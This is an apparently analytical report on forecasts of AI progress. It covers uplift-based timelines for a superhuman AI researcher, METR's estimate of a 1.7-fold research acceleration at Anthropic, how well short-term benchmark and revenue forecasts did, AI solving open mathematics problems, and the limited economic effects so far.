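None of the three inputs is well measured. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April survey. The company's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months because researchers he respects felt that progress was slower.

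The same formula shows how much the date depends on these choices:

| Present uplift | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The highest value for present uplift implies an excess 15 times that of the lowest, yet switching between them changes the date by less than two years. If staff always exaggerated the excess by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. However, they may exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic, which would make the doubling look too fast.

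The full model also allows for AI speeding up research along the way. The authors then adjusted its output by their own judgment:

| Author | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The group had already moved these medians to earlier dates in its April update. According to Lee, Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because the group assumed that time horizons were doubling faster.

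Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the authors found mildly encouraging. The agreement is less reassuring than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs and ran all three through the same model.

### Why a 1.7-fold acceleration was such a surprise

In November METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4%. thezvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

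A factor of 1.7 may sound modest beside the uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo had assumed in August. But that was a speed-up in programming, and this is a speed-up in AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from growing compute. If doubling progress takes an eightfold gain in researchers' productivity, Redwood Research's figure for the group's model, and the relationship is a simple power law, a 1.7-fold acceleration needs

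8^(log₂ 1.7) ≈ 4.9

or about a fivefold gain in productivity. Going from an uplift of 2 to one of 5 means two doublings of the excess, which at five months each would take until June 2027. METR's estimate was for October 2026. This is only a sketch of a much more complicated model, and it generously treats coding uplift as if it applied to all research work. Even so, it puts the result eight months ahead of Kokotajlo's expectations.

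By Lifland and colleagues' reckoning, the acceleration was also five months ahead of the one in the *AI 2027* story. They produced new dates for SAR in several ways:

| Method | What it uses | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress in AI's ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |
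| Automation at Anthropic | The share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing research speed-up that comes with each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Feedback from better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | Median February 2027 |

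Of 1,000 futures simulated from Kokotajlo's August forecast, fewer than 40 reach a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The filtered model keeps only the futures that match. SAR arrives very soon in these, because only simulations with rapid improvement get that far by November. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moves the date later, since progress between May and November then looks less steep.

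Filtering treats 1.7 as an exact measurement, but at the low end of METR's range, AI's factor is only about 1.2, well within what forecasters had expected. Somebody who fully trusted the August model would start by giving an acceleration of 1.7 or more a 4% probability, or odds of 24 to 1 against. METR's evidence would have to be over 24 times likelier with such an acceleration than without it to make the acceleration more likely than not. If the evidence were ten times likelier, the probability would rise to about 29%.

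The authors evidently trust METR more than they trust their old model. That is reasonable, since METR saw Anthropic's internal data and the model relied on guesses about that data. But the authors had not worked out why the model was wrong, and they describe their analysis as highly preliminary.

The simpler methods don't depend on the model being right, and most of them also point to 2027. But their capability scores, productivity reports and automation figures come largely from Anthropic, so an error in how the company measures itself could shift most of the dates at once. How much of the acceleration is due to AI is also in dispute. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

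Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of one report about one company. A forecast that moves so easily could move back, for example if the next few models disappoint. thezvi, by contrast, argues that people who changed their dates in November should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months.

### Most short-term forecasts were too slow

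In October 2026, Todd checked his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The table combines his figures with LEAP's. Annualised revenue is the revenue a company would earn in a full year at its current rate.

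| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
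| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The time-horizon forecast was out of date before the survey closed. When the panel began answering, the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected it to roughly double by December. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that nearly matched the December forecast. The experts' median forecast for reaching an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

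Todd did better on time horizons. His forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track in October. He attributes his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast one continued. He also thought about scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

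The second mistake gets worse over time. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 10% in six months. A forecaster who expects five more points every six months predicts 30% two years later, while one who expects the log-odds to keep rising at the same rate predicts 69%.

### Company leaders, and *AI 2027*

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were the main group to predict progress too early, and only slightly. By his rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Of five well-known predictions whose deadlines have passed, it counts one as a success, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce that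 year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The two verdicts differ partly because predictions that come true late get no credit in the ledger. By January 2026, according to Observer, the head of Claude Code was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, so Amodei was not far off about his own company. Musk was much further off. Five predictions are too few to rank anybody, and one of the five was Geoffrey Hinton's old claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

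The State of AI Report has graded its own ten predictions for the past year. Lee reports that two were right, five partly right and three wrong, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions counts as right only if it meets all of them.

*AI 2027* describes a superhuman programmer arriving in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published. In February 2026 its authors estimated that events were moving about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, and in August they put the figure at 70% to 90%. At two-thirds of the scenario's pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in early 2028, and at 70% to 90%, between May and December 2027. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, though its dates were earlier than its authors' own medians.

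The earlier grade of about 65% averaged measures that were progressing at very different rates. A critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that the grade came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, AI's uplift to research had then reached only 17% of what they had predicted. That uplift drives the second half of the story, so the scenario was doing badly on the most important measure. One reply noted that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. If METR's later estimate is right, research acceleration has now overtaken the scenario's prediction too.

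### The largest miss was in mathematics

In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

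LEAP's experts were closer but still far off. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues recorded a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, or about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to expect rapid progress, and Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

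One early success doesn't prove that a median was wrong, because a forecaster with a median of 2054 may still think 2026 possible. But forecasters kept missing after September. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters were still predicting 2035. By then they had seen AI solve one Millennium problem and hundreds of other open problems.

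Todd had suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many people who forecast a late AGI date rely on some version of that gap, so its absence in mathematics matters more to AGI forecasts than another high benchmark score. The gap may still exist in work whose results a computer can't check the way it can check a proof. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making better AI. If he is right, the result is a bigger step toward SAR than toward an AI that can run a hospital department.

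### From short-term scores to AGI dates

Todd's scoring makes slow forecasts look slightly worse than they will in the end, because he did it before many of the deadlines. In October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have turned out too low, but usually not too high. For example, Todd himself expected the leading companies' revenue to reach $225 billion a year by December, which may prove too optimistic, but the result wasn't known yet.

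The questions also cover the same 18 months, in which AI improved quickly by almost every measure, so anyone who expected fast progress did well on all of them. The scores are therefore more like one good prediction than five or six. A slowdown could have reversed the ranking, and the scores don't show who would notice one in 2029.

AGI forecasts also have to extrapolate from benchmarks to jobs, and the evidence on that step is less favourable to short timelines. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI completes the tasks that their own staff give it. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and on tasks of about nine minutes at Google. Based on the models' general capability scores, the expected task lengths on METR's scale would be roughly nine hours and six hours, or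 33 and 41 times as long. The task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

Part of this gap was predictable, because experts who know the software can be around ten times as fast as the people METR times, but that leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The gap is smaller at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. On METR's tasks, a model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would have a 50% horizon of only about an hour. In real work AI seems to fail fairly often even on short tasks, but length makes less difference than on METR's tasks. Such failures would be a serious problem for a company that wanted to dismiss its engineers, but less so for one that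 can check the output and try again.

Most forecasters were right about the economy, including people who badly underestimated AI's abilities in mathematics and programming. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

This fits Naam's view that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, but it also fits a long delay between ability and use. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027. According to a commenter there, the post's central scenario allows up to ten years after AGI before AI actually does half of those jobs. On that view, one would expect steady employment figures in 2026 whether AGI is two years away or twenty. AI revenue is also still tiny, since $100 billion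 a year is about a thousandth of the world's output.

LEAP's panel has barely changed its view of AI's long-term impact. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, as AI surpassed several of their short-term forecasts, the experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of these two groups raised their rating by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.
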